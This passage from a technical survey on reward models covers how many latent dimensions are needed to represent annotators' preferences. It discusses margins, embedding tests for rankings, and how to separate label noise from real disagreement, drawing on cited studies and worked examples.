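Sign rank requires only that each difference in reward have the right sign, however small the difference is. In the circle example with a million annotators, cos(θ_i − θ_p) is 1 for an annotator's own prompt and about 0.99999999998 for the next one. The margin measures how close a model comes to such ties. It is the smallest absolute value of the inner product between any weight vector and any feature difference, with all of them scaled to length 1. In this example, the margin is about 5 × 10^−12.

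More dimensions can make the margin much larger. One way is to replace each point on the circle with a random vector of plus and minus ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a prompt's vector matches its supporter's vector and overlaps very little with any other. About 900 dimensions are enough to give a margin of 0.23. If regularisation keeps reward differences below 10, a Bradley–Terry model can give every recorded preference a probability of about 91%. On the circle, the same limit leaves some probabilities indistinguishable from 50%.

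Bangachev and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let μ be the best margin possible with unlimited dimensions. A margin almost as large is possible with a number of dimensions proportional to

log(min{n, P}) / μ².

The proof starts from an embedding with the best margin and randomly projects the vectors on one side of the table, such as the feature differences, into fewer dimensions. The projection changes lengths only slightly, and a large margin leaves room for these changes. The team shows that suitable vectors for the other side must still exist. Chatziafratis and Indyk note that random projection doesn't help if every comparison must be preserved and the closest ones are nearly ties.

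If each annotator departs from the majority on at most c of P prompts, 2c + 1 dimensions can represent the table, but the margin can be tiny. With ten departures and 500 prompts, Bangachev and colleagues' bound guarantees a margin of only about 5 × 10^−61. A number of dimensions proportional to c log P gives a margin of about 1/(2√c), or 0.16 in this example. They also proved that the hardest tables of this kind need a number of dimensions proportional to c log(P/c) for such a margin. For a fixed c, the requirement therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of prompts.

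Some tables don't allow a large margin, however many dimensions the model has. A bound that Bangachev and colleagues derive from earlier work implies that the margin is at most the table's largest singular value divided by √(nP). A developer can compute this limit quickly for a complete table. If 1,000 annotators answer 500 prompts by tossing coins, the limit is about 0.076. With reward differences of at most 10, no model can give every recorded label a probability above 68%. Raising d to the ceiling would reproduce the labels, but only with low confidence in some of them or with very large rewards.

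Bangachev and colleagues show that a larger margin lets a model tolerate coarser rounding of its coordinates and larger changes to its inputs. Both help a reward model, because developers store its numbers at limited precision and small edits to a response change the response's features.

### Free coordinates and features computed from text

In the proofs, each response can be given any coordinates, but a reward model also has to work out coordinates for unlabelled responses from their text alone. In the construction with one feature per annotator, a new response has no coordinates until every annotator has ranked it. A network could memorise the coordinates of the training responses without learning a rule that works for new ones.

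Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, measured this gap in document search. They fixed the document vectors and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each query, which gives a lower bound on what the geometry allows. On 20 data sets, they compared this bound with the results of networks that compute query vectors from text.

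The directly optimised vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly every task, even with a small 768-dimensional encoder. The networks rarely retrieved more than half and often retrieved less than a quarter. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning, fine-tuning produced nearly perfect results on the training queries but not on new ones.

| Share of relevant documents found on BRIGHT | Dimensions | Training queries | Held-out queries |
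|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 768 | 95.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, fine-tuned | 2,560 | 98.2% | 24.5% |

LIMIT, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues, is an even clearer example. Its queries are as simple as "Who likes Quokkas?", and exactly two of 50,000 documents are relevant to each. Five dimensions could therefore represent the whole table. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model, with 2,560 dimensions, found every relevant document for the training queries but only 6.8% of those for held-out queries, although it had seen all of these documents in training. A model that keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues suggest that matching individual words suits this task better. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite work that closed much of the gap on LIMIT by fine-tuning single-vector models for the task.

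More training may not always help. Wikum and colleagues constructed a task that a small neural network with one hidden layer can perform perfectly, but that a broad class of learning methods cannot learn efficiently. In this task, the documents that a query should retrieve depend on whether certain hidden sets of keywords contain an odd or even number of words from the query. Adding one word can change the answer, and averages over the training data contain almost no information about which keywords matter. The methods in this class, which include some forms of gradient descent, use the data only through such averages, so they need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

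In a reward model, the annotators' weights are the free vectors, because each annotator in the training data can have their own. The network must learn to compute the features of new responses. When held-out accuracy is low, a version of the test by Wikum and colleagues can help locate the problem. It freezes the feature network and fits each annotator's weights directly to their held-out labels. If even these weights fit badly, the features cannot express the annotators' preferences, either because there are too few of them or because they measure the wrong things. If these weights fit well but those learned from the training labels do not, the features can express the preferences but training did not find weights that generalise. The test needs many more held-out labels per annotator than features, because d weights can fit almost any d labels.

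## Testing complete rankings for a low-dimensional fit

When every annotator has ranked the same responses, a developer can test whether an exact embedding in d dimensions exists. The test is always fast for d = 1. It is hard in general for d = 2 and above, but for most real sets of rankings a program can show in under a second that no such embedding exists.

### One dimension

An exact embedding on a line orders both the responses and the annotators, and a program can check a property of each order. The order of the responses is single-peaked, meaning that from left to right each annotator's liking rises to a peak and then falls, or only rises, or only falls. The order of the annotators is single-crossing, meaning that from left to right their preference between any two responses switches at most once. The switch comes at the midpoint between the two responses, because annotators to the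 left of it are nearer to the left-hand response.

If suitable orders exist, the distances remain to be found. This is a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that standard software solves efficiently. Write x(i) for the position of annotator i and x(y) for the position of response y. Elkind and colleagues give these constraints for every pair of responses with y to the left of y′:

- x(i) + 1 ≤ (x(y) + x(y′))/2 if annotator i prefers y
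- x(i) − 1 ≥ (x(y) + x(y′))/2 if annotator i prefers y′
- x(y) + 1 ≤ x(y′)

The 1s stand in for strict inequalities. They don't rule out any rankings that would otherwise fit, since multiplying all positions by a large enough number widens every gap to at least 1. For the two original hiccup annotators, one solution puts A, B and C at 0, 4 and 6 and the annotators at 0 and 4. This is the earlier placement with every position doubled.

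A profile can have many single-peaked orders, but Doignon and Falmagne showed in 1994 that they don't all need to be tested. Consider two hypothetical annotators, one far to the left of all the responses, who ranks them from left to right, and one far to the right, who ranks them in reverse. A single-peaked order is compatible with the profile if these two could be added at the ends of the annotators' order without breaking the single-crossing property. If a profile fits on a line at all, it fits with any compatible order, so one linear program is enough.

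The whole test runs in polynomial time. Doignon and Falmagne start from the order of the annotators, as do Elkind and Faliszewski in a similar 2014 method. Knoblauch (2008), in *Recognizing One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles*, starts from the order of the responses. Her procedure first counts the distinct rankings, because responses on a line can produce only a limited number of them (at most 46 for ten responses). After identical rankings are merged, the linear program for ten responses therefore has at most 56 unknowns and about 2,100 inequalities, even with a million annotators.

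Principal component analysis (PCA) can't replace this test. Knoblauch's counterexample uses the same two rankings as the hiccup example, A > B > C and B > C > A. PCA finds the directions in which annotators differ. These two don't differ about B and C, so PCA puts B and C at the same point, although both annotators prefer B to C.

### A profile that passes both order checks

Even when the responses and annotators can be put in suitable orders along a line, there may be no positions whose distances reproduce the rankings. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger, in *The one-dimensional Euclidean preferences*, give an example with three annotators and six responses. The order A, B, C, D, E, F and its reverse are the only ones on which all three rankings are single-peaked, and the annotators are single-crossing in the order 1, 2, 3. In the last column of the table, each letter stands for that response's position.

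| Annotator | Ranking | Two of the preferences | What they require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, B, A, D, E, F | C over B, A over D | B + C < A + D |
| 2 | C, D, B, E, F, A | F over A, B over E | A + F < B + E |
| 3 | E, D, C, F, B, A | E over D, C over F | D + E < C + F |

Annotator 1 prefers C to B and so must be to the right of the midpoint of B and C, (B + C)/2. The annotator also prefers A to D and so must be to the left of (A + D)/2. The first midpoint must therefore be smaller than the second, which gives the inequality in the top row. The other rows work the same way. Adding the three inequalities puts all six letters on both sides, so their sum would have to be smaller than itself.

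The profile narrowly fails to fit on a line. With the responses at 0, 8, 12, 16, 22 and 27 and the annotators at 10.5, 13.75 and 19.25, the line reproduces 44 of the 45 preferences. The only error is that annotator 1 is nearer to D than to A. Any three rankings of six responses fit in a plane, so this single preference would make the exact test give d = 2 instead of d = 1.

Each order check has a list of two small forbidden patterns, but Chen and colleagues proved that no finite list can replace the linear program for embeddings on a line. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a profile of 2k annotators and 4k responses that does not fit on a line, but fits if any one annotator is removed. Suppose a finite list existed and its largest pattern had t annotators. A profile from this construction with more than t annotators would contain a pattern from the list that does not include at least one of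 the annotators. Removing that annotator would not remove the pattern, yet the remaining profile fits on a line, which is a contradiction. A developer could therefore find that every group of 100 annotators fits on a line even though the full profile does not.

### Two or more dimensions

In a plane, the constraints are no longer linear because they involve products of annotators' and responses' coordinates. Peters proved that for every fixed d of at least 2, deciding whether an exact embedding exists is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities. An efficient method for either problem would give one for the other. Both are NP-hard and may be harder than any problem in NP.

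Peters's proof uses fairly ordinary rankings. The responses come in pairs, everyone ranks the pairs in the same order, and annotators disagree only about which response in each pair is better. Each ranking then holds the same information as one pairwise label per prompt.

Because the embeddings of some profiles need exponentially many binary digits, a program that prints the coordinates needs exponential time for those profiles, whether or not P equals NP. Exponentially many digits are always enough, and on a line polynomially many are enough. With Manhattan distance, the problem is in NP for every d, because a linear program can check a guessed order of all the points along each axis.

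Peters ran a leading solver for polynomial inequalities on profiles from PrefLib for up to an hour each. Except for trivial profiles with three alternatives, it could not determine whether any of them fit in two or three dimensions. Dvořák and colleagues later used specialised methods to test all 7,743 complete profiles in PrefLib for a fit in two dimensions. They found that 383 fit and 7,300 do not, with 60 undecided. Their methods settled 98.7% of the profiles in under a second each, so worst-case hardness is a poor reason to skip the test.

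### Finding a lower bound on d

These methods are fast because a small part of a profile is often enough to rule out a plane. A cyclic profile of size k needs k − 1 dimensions, so finding one rules out any smaller d. The search checks, for each cyclic order of k responses, whether the annotators' rankings of those k include every rotation of it. Ten responses have 1,260 cyclic orders of four, and about 1.1 million of all sizes from four to ten, so a complete search is practical. The number of annotators who hold the rarest rotation is worth recording, because if only one in a thousand does, the lower bound may depend on that person's mistake.

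With four responses, an exact test for the plane is easy. Up to renaming the responses, only three lists of 18 rankings are possible, and a profile fits if and only if one of these lists contains all its rankings. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, apply this test to every set of four responses in a larger profile. They also found 543 corresponding lists for five responses, which they believe is all of them, and about 230,000 for six, which they believe is far from all.

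Dvořák and colleagues added a test based on preferences that only one or two annotators hold. If only one annotator prefers some response to another, a straight line separates that annotator from everyone else, so they must be at a corner of the convex hull of all the annotators. If two such annotators are also the only two who share some preference, they must be at neighbouring corners. A corner has only two neighbours, so a profile that requires an annotator to have three does not fit in a plane. If the required neighbours form a closed ring, no annotator outside the ring can be at a corner.

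This test alone ruled out a plane for 7,128 PrefLib profiles, with a median time of 0.04 seconds. Searching for the pattern of three annotators and eight responses described earlier ruled out a plane for 6,914, with a median time of 0.005 seconds. A search for cyclic profiles is still useful because neither test detects the cyclic profile of size 4. That profile has too few responses to contain the pattern, and its four annotators form a proper ring.

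Passing all these tests does not prove that a profile fits. Peters showed that, for any number of dimensions, no finite list of forbidden patterns is complete. A response that everyone ranks last can be left out before testing. Any embedding of the other responses can include it at a point far away, so it never increases the d that the ideal-point model needs.

### Multidimensional unfolding

When an exact embedding does not exist, or no program can find one, a developer can look for a placement with small errors. Psychologists call this multidimensional unfolding. A standard loss is a version of Kruskal's stress:

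S = Σ_i Σ_j (δ_ij − t_ij)² / Σ_i Σ_j δ_ij², where δ_ij = ‖v_i − z(j)‖.

Here δ_ij is the distance from annotator i to response j, and t_ij is a target distance. The targets can be any numbers that never decrease going down annotator i's ranking. Fitting alternates between using isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing targets closest to the current distances, with the points fixed, and using a local search to move the points, with the targets fixed. The result can depend on the starting positions, so trying many is sensible.

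This loss allows all the targets to be equal, so the degenerate placement from earlier, with every annotator at the centre of a circle of responses, gives S = 0 for any set of rankings. Putting all the responses at one point, away from the annotators, also gives S = 0. Peters cites a partial remedy by Busing, Groenen and Heiser (2005), which penalises solutions with too little variation relative to the average. The Bradley–Terry likelihood does not reward such placements, because equal distances give each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

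A low value of S is therefore weak evidence of a good fit. A better check is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is strictly nearer.

### What real rankings show

Irish voters rank candidates, so their ballots can be used to test for a low-dimensional fit. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier analysed complete rankings from the 2002 general election, 3,800 of nine candidates in Dublin West and 3,662 of twelve in Dublin North. They searched for the order of candidates that makes the most voters single-peaked. Checking whether one order suits every voter is easy. Finding the order that suits the most voters is NP-hard, but the search took less than three seconds for each constituency.

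Each candidate has a position on two axes. If candidate a lies inside the rectangle with a voter's favourite at one corner and candidate b at the opposite corner, a single-peaked voter must prefer a to b. The voter need not prefer candidates outside the rectangle to b. Some versions of the test also allow a few candidates who don't fit to be left out of each voter's ranking.

| Share of voters who fit | Dublin West | Dublin North |
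|---|---|---|
| One axis | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Two axes | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| Two axes, leaving out up to one candidate per voter | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| Two axes, leaving out up to two | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Two axes, leaving out up to three | 100% | 99.5% |

Every profile that fits on a line is single-peaked, so the first row also shows that no placement on a line can reproduce more than 2.9% of the Dublin West rankings.

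The figures for two axes are weaker evidence about distances in a plane, because two-axis single-peakedness rules out very little. Counting the possible rankings of five candidates shows the difference.

| Condition | Most rankings of five candidates it allows, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Distance on a line | 11 |
| Single-peaked on one axis | 16 |
| Distance in a plane | 46 |
| Single-peaked on two axes | 96 |

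Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker condition fits better but predicts less. They also chose the axes using the same voters whose fit they report. They say that two-dimensional distance-based models also fitted the ballots well in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

Escoffier and colleagues measured how well distances in a plane fit PrefLib profiles. For each profile, they started with the most common rankings and added less common ones as long as their program could find an exact embedding. The resulting shares of voters are lower bounds, since a better choice of rankings or a longer search might cover more voters. The table's second column leaves out profiles so small that they always fit.

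| Candidates | Profiles found to fit completely | Average share of voters who fit | Largest share of possible rankings a plane allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 of 13 | at least 87% | 38% |
| 6 | 3 of 18 | at least 59% | 14% |
| 7 | 5 of 22 | at least 60% | 4% |
| 8 | 1 of 27 | at least 42% | 0.9% |

With eight candidates, a plane allows fewer than 1% of the possible rankings, yet on average at least 42% of voters gave one of them. The voters' rankings are therefore far from uniformly random. However, they need not come from distances in a plane, because a few very popular rankings could produce the same result.

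The 7,300 PrefLib profiles that do not fit in a plane are weaker evidence about annotators than one might expect from so many profiles. Judging by the names of the data sets, more than two-thirds of the 7,743 profiles are about sport, where a "voter" may be a race or a weekly table instead of a person. Even a few voters can also be enough to rule out a complete fit. When Escoffier and colleagues drew rankings of eight candidates at random, nearly all profiles with fewer than four voters fitted in a plane, but almost none with more than six did.

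Neither Escoffier and colleagues nor Dvořák and colleagues report results for three or more dimensions, and both list the extension as future work. All these studies measure fit by counting complete rankings, whereas a reward model's accuracy is measured on pairs. In the example with six responses, the line reproduces only two of the three rankings but 98% of the pairwise preferences.

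## Separating label noise from disagreement

Annotators misread responses, click the wrong button and waver over close calls. Label noise is the variation in an annotator's answers that does not reflect a stable preference. Because tests for an exact embedding treat every recorded preference as true, label noise can raise the number of dimensions the embedding needs or make an exact embedding impossible.

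### Errors within one annotator's labels

Annotator 1 in the hiccup example ranks A first, B second and C third. Suppose this annotator labels the three pairs separately and gets only A against C wrong. The labels are then A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that no number of dimensions can represent.

If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the labels for three responses form a cycle with probability

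e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

An annotator's labels for three responses form a cycle if only the comparison between the best and worst responses is wrong, or if only the other two comparisons are wrong. If each comparison independently has a 10% chance of error, the chance of a cycle is 9%. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so one annotator's labels would contain about 11 cycles on average.

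If each label is independently correct 90% of the time, the chance that all 45 pairwise labels for ten responses are correct is 0.9^45, or 0.9%. Some errors don't prevent an exact embedding, because reversing two neighbours in a ranking gives another valid ranking. Even so, the total probability that the labels fit any of the 10! rankings is only 2.5%.

An annotator who ranks responses directly can't produce a cycle, but can still make mistakes. Cycles are also an imperfect measure of error in pairwise labels. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using them to measure annotators' self-consistency, on the assumption that annotators apply the same criteria throughout, which they may not. Zhang and colleagues built the cyclic data sets for their pair-scoring model by changing the criterion between comparisons, for example from honesty to helpfulness. *Multiple latent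 orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly suggests that cycles in language models' choices can arise from a mixture of several consistent orderings.

### Errors across annotators

When each prompt has only one pair of responses, cycles are impossible, and errors raise the sign rank instead. Suppose 1,000 annotators agree completely about 500 pairs. One feature is enough to represent their preferences. If each label has some chance of being wrong, the counting argument used earlier for random tables gives the following minimums.

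| Chance that a label is wrong | Features needed for almost every resulting table |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | at least 8 |
| 10% | at least 13 |
| 20% | at least 22 |
| 30% | at least 28 |
| 50% | at least 32 |

With a 10% error rate, there are about 2^234,000 typical tables. A model with 12 dimensions can produce fewer than 2^219,000 of them, so almost all need more dimensions. The annotators in this example all have the same preferences, so the extra dimensions represent only mistakes. Adding annotators and prompts makes the problem worse, because the minimum number of dimensions grows with the size of the table.

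The remedy is to let d describe the reward differences and expect some labels to contradict them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard random-utility model for reward models. Each annotator has a fixed utility for each response. When comparing two responses, the annotator adds an independent random amount to each utility and picks the response with the larger total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

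In the example with a 10% error rate, a model with a single feature and a reward difference of 2.2 on every prompt gives each correct label a probability of 90%. This model ranks the responses as every annotator prefers, even though it contradicts about 50,000 of the 500,000 labels, and a model that reproduced every label would have fit the errors too.

### Estimating true disagreement

Two people with identical preferences disagree whenever exactly one of them makes a mistake. If each errs with probability e, this happens with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 25.5% for an error rate of 15%. Now suppose that their true preferences differ on a share t of pairs. On those pairs, their labels differ unless exactly one of them errs. Writing S for 2e(1 − e), the observed disagreement is

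D = (1 − t)S + t(1 − S), which gives t = (D − S)/(1 − 2S).

If D is 35% and S is 25.5%, true disagreement is 0.095/0.49, or about 19%.

The observed disagreement alone cannot determine t. A rate of 35% could mean that annotators never err and truly disagree on 35% of pairs, or that their preferences always agree and they err 23% of the time. Having the same person label each pair twice can distinguish these cases. If the two errors are independent and the person's preference has not changed, the labels differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so the rate at which people contradict themselves estimates S.

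The estimate of t is sensitive to errors in S. With 75 repeated labels, the standard error of S in this example is about five percentage points. Moving S up or down by that much changes the estimate of true disagreement to 12% or 25%.

Annotators who label a pair twice will seem more consistent than they are if they remember their first answer. If they always favour the response on the left, they will repeat that mistake unless the order changes. A developer should therefore wait before repeating a pair, hide the earlier answer and reverse the order of the responses.

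### When the error rate varies

The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but under the Bradley–Terry model, errors are more common when two responses have similar rewards. Suppose annotators never err on half the pairs and err 30% of the time on the rest. They would then contradict themselves on 21% of repeated pairs. If their true preferences differ on 20% of pairs, the formula's answer depends on how many of those pairs are in the error-free half.

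| Where true disagreements occur | Observed disagreement | Estimate of t | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on pairs with errors | 24.2% | 6% | 20% |
| Equally on both kinds of pair | 32.6% | 20% | 20% |
| Only on pairs without errors | 41.0% | 34% | 20% |

The first row is plausible because annotators may have weak preferences in opposite directions. Calculating t separately for close and clear pairs would remove the bias in this example.

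Differences in attention between annotators cause another bias. If half the annotators never err and the other half err 30% of the time, people who label the same pair twice contradict themselves 21% of the time on average. But two randomly chosen people with identical preferences disagree on 25.5% of pairs, so the formula would give a true disagreement of 8% when there is none. The gap between the two rates is twice the variance of annotators' error rates. Estimating each person's error rate avoids this bias, but requires enough repeated labels from each.

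### How consistent annotators are

Few researchers measure annotators' self-consistency. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language processing, report asking the same annotators the same questions again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot responses that draw on personal information. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

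| First answer | Repeated pairs | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

If every change were a reversal caused by random error, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%, with about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. These are probably overestimates, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change, and some may have changed their minds. The difference between strong and slight preferences fits the Bradley–Terry model, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their reward model.

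Figures on agreement between annotators are easier to find. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life.

These figures can't be combined with the repeat-label results. Participants in the memory study contradicted themselves on 32% of pairs, while the experts disagreed with each other on 28.6%, so the formula would give a negative value for true disagreement. S and D need to come from the same annotators and the same kind of pairs.

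The report-generation paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy, but the true limit can be higher. If the experts had the same preferences and erred independently at a constant rate, that agreement would imply an error rate of 17%. A model that knew their preferences perfectly would then match 83% of their labels, missing only the ones they got wrong.

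The form of the question also affects disagreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs and could declare a tie. Their answers differed on 30% of pairs, mostly because one group declared a tie and the other had a preference. They preferred opposite responses on only 4.5% of pairs. If the researchers had required a choice, annotators would probably have chosen at random in some of those ties.

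### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in two data sets of chatbot responses. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. After leaving out pairs where everyone chose a tie or only a slight preference, they found disagreement on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each data set and listed likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

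| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences instead of annotation errors. The causes they propose are plausible, and a latent dimension could represent one such as a taste for brevity. But they inferred these causes from the responses, without asking the annotators again, and someone who picked the longer answer might pick the shorter one next week. The amount of disagreement doesn't distinguish preferences from errors either. Ignoring ties, four annotators with identical preferences and a 12% error rate would fail to agree unanimously on 40% of pairs.

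Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in individual annotators' ratings. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The team found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. Because the team selected these cases for their inconsistency, they do not give an error rate.

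The team also examined PluriHarms, in which annotators rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale. When prompts had nearly the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a systematic bias that standard noise models would miss. But the scale could explain part of the difference, since someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to vary.

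A repeat-label test cannot detect a bias that affects an annotator in the same way every time. In simulated driving tasks, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed people's choices by training them or rewording the question, while aiming to leave their underlying reward function unchanged. Asking the same question in different words might reveal such an effect.

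Annotators can also fail to notice changes to their own answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time. This is evidence that people don't monitor their choices closely, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose differently if asked again.

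### What errors do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed at random. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average reward margin of a small model, and reversing 33% halved that of a larger one. Accuracy fell much less, and the small model's was still above 61% with 30% of the labels reversed.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, random label reversals shrink the reward margin between two responses. If 90% of annotators prefer one response and 16% of the labels are randomly reversed, the recorded share preferring it falls to 77%, and the best-fitting margin falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the model still ranks that response first. With unlimited data, random reversals preserve the order of each pair as long as they affect fewer than 50% of the labels.

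Errors on close pairs may do more damage. Wu reversed all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins, which changed the small model's preference on 40% of pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed it on only 23%. But reversing every label exaggerates the problem, because an annotator who is merely uncertain would choose the wrong response at most half the time.

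Noise estimates that rely on a model's predictions are harder to interpret. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used the program Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a data set based on Reddit votes. A flagged label might be a mistake, a minority preference or a case that the model predicts badly.

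### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Some researchers estimate annotators' reliability along with the rewards. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give annotator i a reliability β_i between −1 and 1 and use

P(i prefers y to y′) = σ(β_i(r(y) − r(y′))).

An annotator with β = 1 follows the shared reward, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the opposite. This is an inner-product model with d = 1, in which the shared reward is the feature and the annotator's reliability, β, is the weight. With more features, the direction of an annotator's weight vector can represent taste and its length can represent consistency, so the model needs no extra dimension for this kind of reliability.

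Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 comparisons of which of two people looked older. It ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The advantage grew when the team added many artificial annotators who answered carelessly or maliciously. People have true ages, so a negative β in this task means that an annotator is wrong, but for chatbot responses it could also mean that the annotator has the opposite taste.

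Other methods have the same difficulty. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each pair has one noise-free preference and estimate the probability that each label matches it. Suppose the current model gives response A a 90% chance of being the better one, and an annotator with an estimated reliability of 80% chooses B. The method then gives this label a probability of

(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

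of being correct. Training on this label therefore raises the model's probability for B from 10% only towards 31%, whereas ordinary training would push it towards 100%. The annotator's reliability becomes the average of these probabilities over all their labels. Someone who consistently holds a minority view can therefore end up with a low reliability. If it falls below 50%, the method treats each of their labels as evidence for the response they rejected.

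Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how often each annotator chooses the first response, the second or a tie, given each possible true preference. Their method can detect habits such as choosing too many ties, but it also assumes one true preference per comparison. Both teams report better language models after using their methods. However, a model can improve on average while losing minority preferences, so these results do not justify a smaller d.

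Repeated labels offer a way to assess reliability without penalising dissent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator pays attention to a share η of pairs and answers the rest at random. Even when paying attention, the annotator gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2. Two answers to the same pair then agree with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

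If an annotator's repeated labels agree 68% of the time, η(1 − δ) is 0.36. The annotator might be fully consistent but attentive to only 36% of pairs, or always attentive but often undecided. Repeated labels determine only the product, so separating the two explanations requires other evidence.

Pairs with an obvious answer can help separate label noise from disagreement. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of low effort. In the first, the annotator sometimes answers at random, so errors occur even on obvious pairs. In the second, low effort shrinks all the reward differences, so errors are rare when one response is much better. A high error rate on obvious pairs would favour the first model.

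### When reward variance cannot be identified

A model can also predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. Given one MultiPref pair on which annotators strongly disagreed and one on which they didn't, Zhang and colleagues' version gave the disputed pair the higher disagreement score 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Both models predicted preferences with about 66% accuracy.

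Suppose the difference in reward between two responses is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 4. Annotators then prefer the first response 69% of the time, whether the variance comes from disagreement between people, inconsistency within each person, or both. Having each annotator label the same pair several times distinguishes the two sources.

| Source of the variance | Prefer the first response | Give the same answer twice |
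|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between people | 69% | 100% |
| Random variation within each person | 69% | 57% |

A model that represents annotators' positions could use the differences between them in the first row to improve its predictions. In the second row, all annotators have the same average preference, so adding dimensions would not improve the predictions.

Even repeated labels do not determine the scale of the rewards, but the quality thresholds that Fang and colleagues add can determine it. If a response's reward exceeds 0 with probability 84% and exceeds 1 with probability 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. In their method, other reward models or language-model judges can supply the scores for the threshold labels, in which case the scale depends on those scores. The thresholds alone do not separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in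 one person's labels.

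## Partial and pairwise labels

The exact results for complete rankings assume that every annotator has judged every response. In most reward-model data, nearly all of these judgements are missing. A model may give a missing label either value, so missing labels make an exact embedding easier to find. A small d can therefore result from few people having judged the same responses.

### How gaps hide disagreement

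Suppose each prompt has two responses and only one annotator compares them. A pooled score can reproduce every label by giving the preferred response a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, however much the annotators would disagree if they saw the same pairs. (With three or more responses to a prompt, different people's labels can form a cycle, which does rule out a pooled score.)

In the earlier example with two prompts, annotator 1 prefers the short response to both prompts, while annotator 2 prefers the short one about hiccups and the long one about history. The table adds their labels one at a time to show how much they must overlap to reveal the disagreement.

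| Labels so far | Annotator 1, hiccups | Annotator 1, history | Annotator 2, hiccups | Annotator 2, history | Smallest model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | short | – | – | long | Pooled score |
| 3 | short | short | – | long | One feature, weights of either sign |
| 4 | short | short | short | long | Two features |

The third label means that the annotators disagree about history, so no pooled score fits. One feature can still fit the first three labels if the annotators' weights on it have opposite signs, but it then predicts that annotator 2 prefers the long response about hiccups. The fourth label contradicts that prediction. One feature would have been enough if annotator 2 had chosen the long response.

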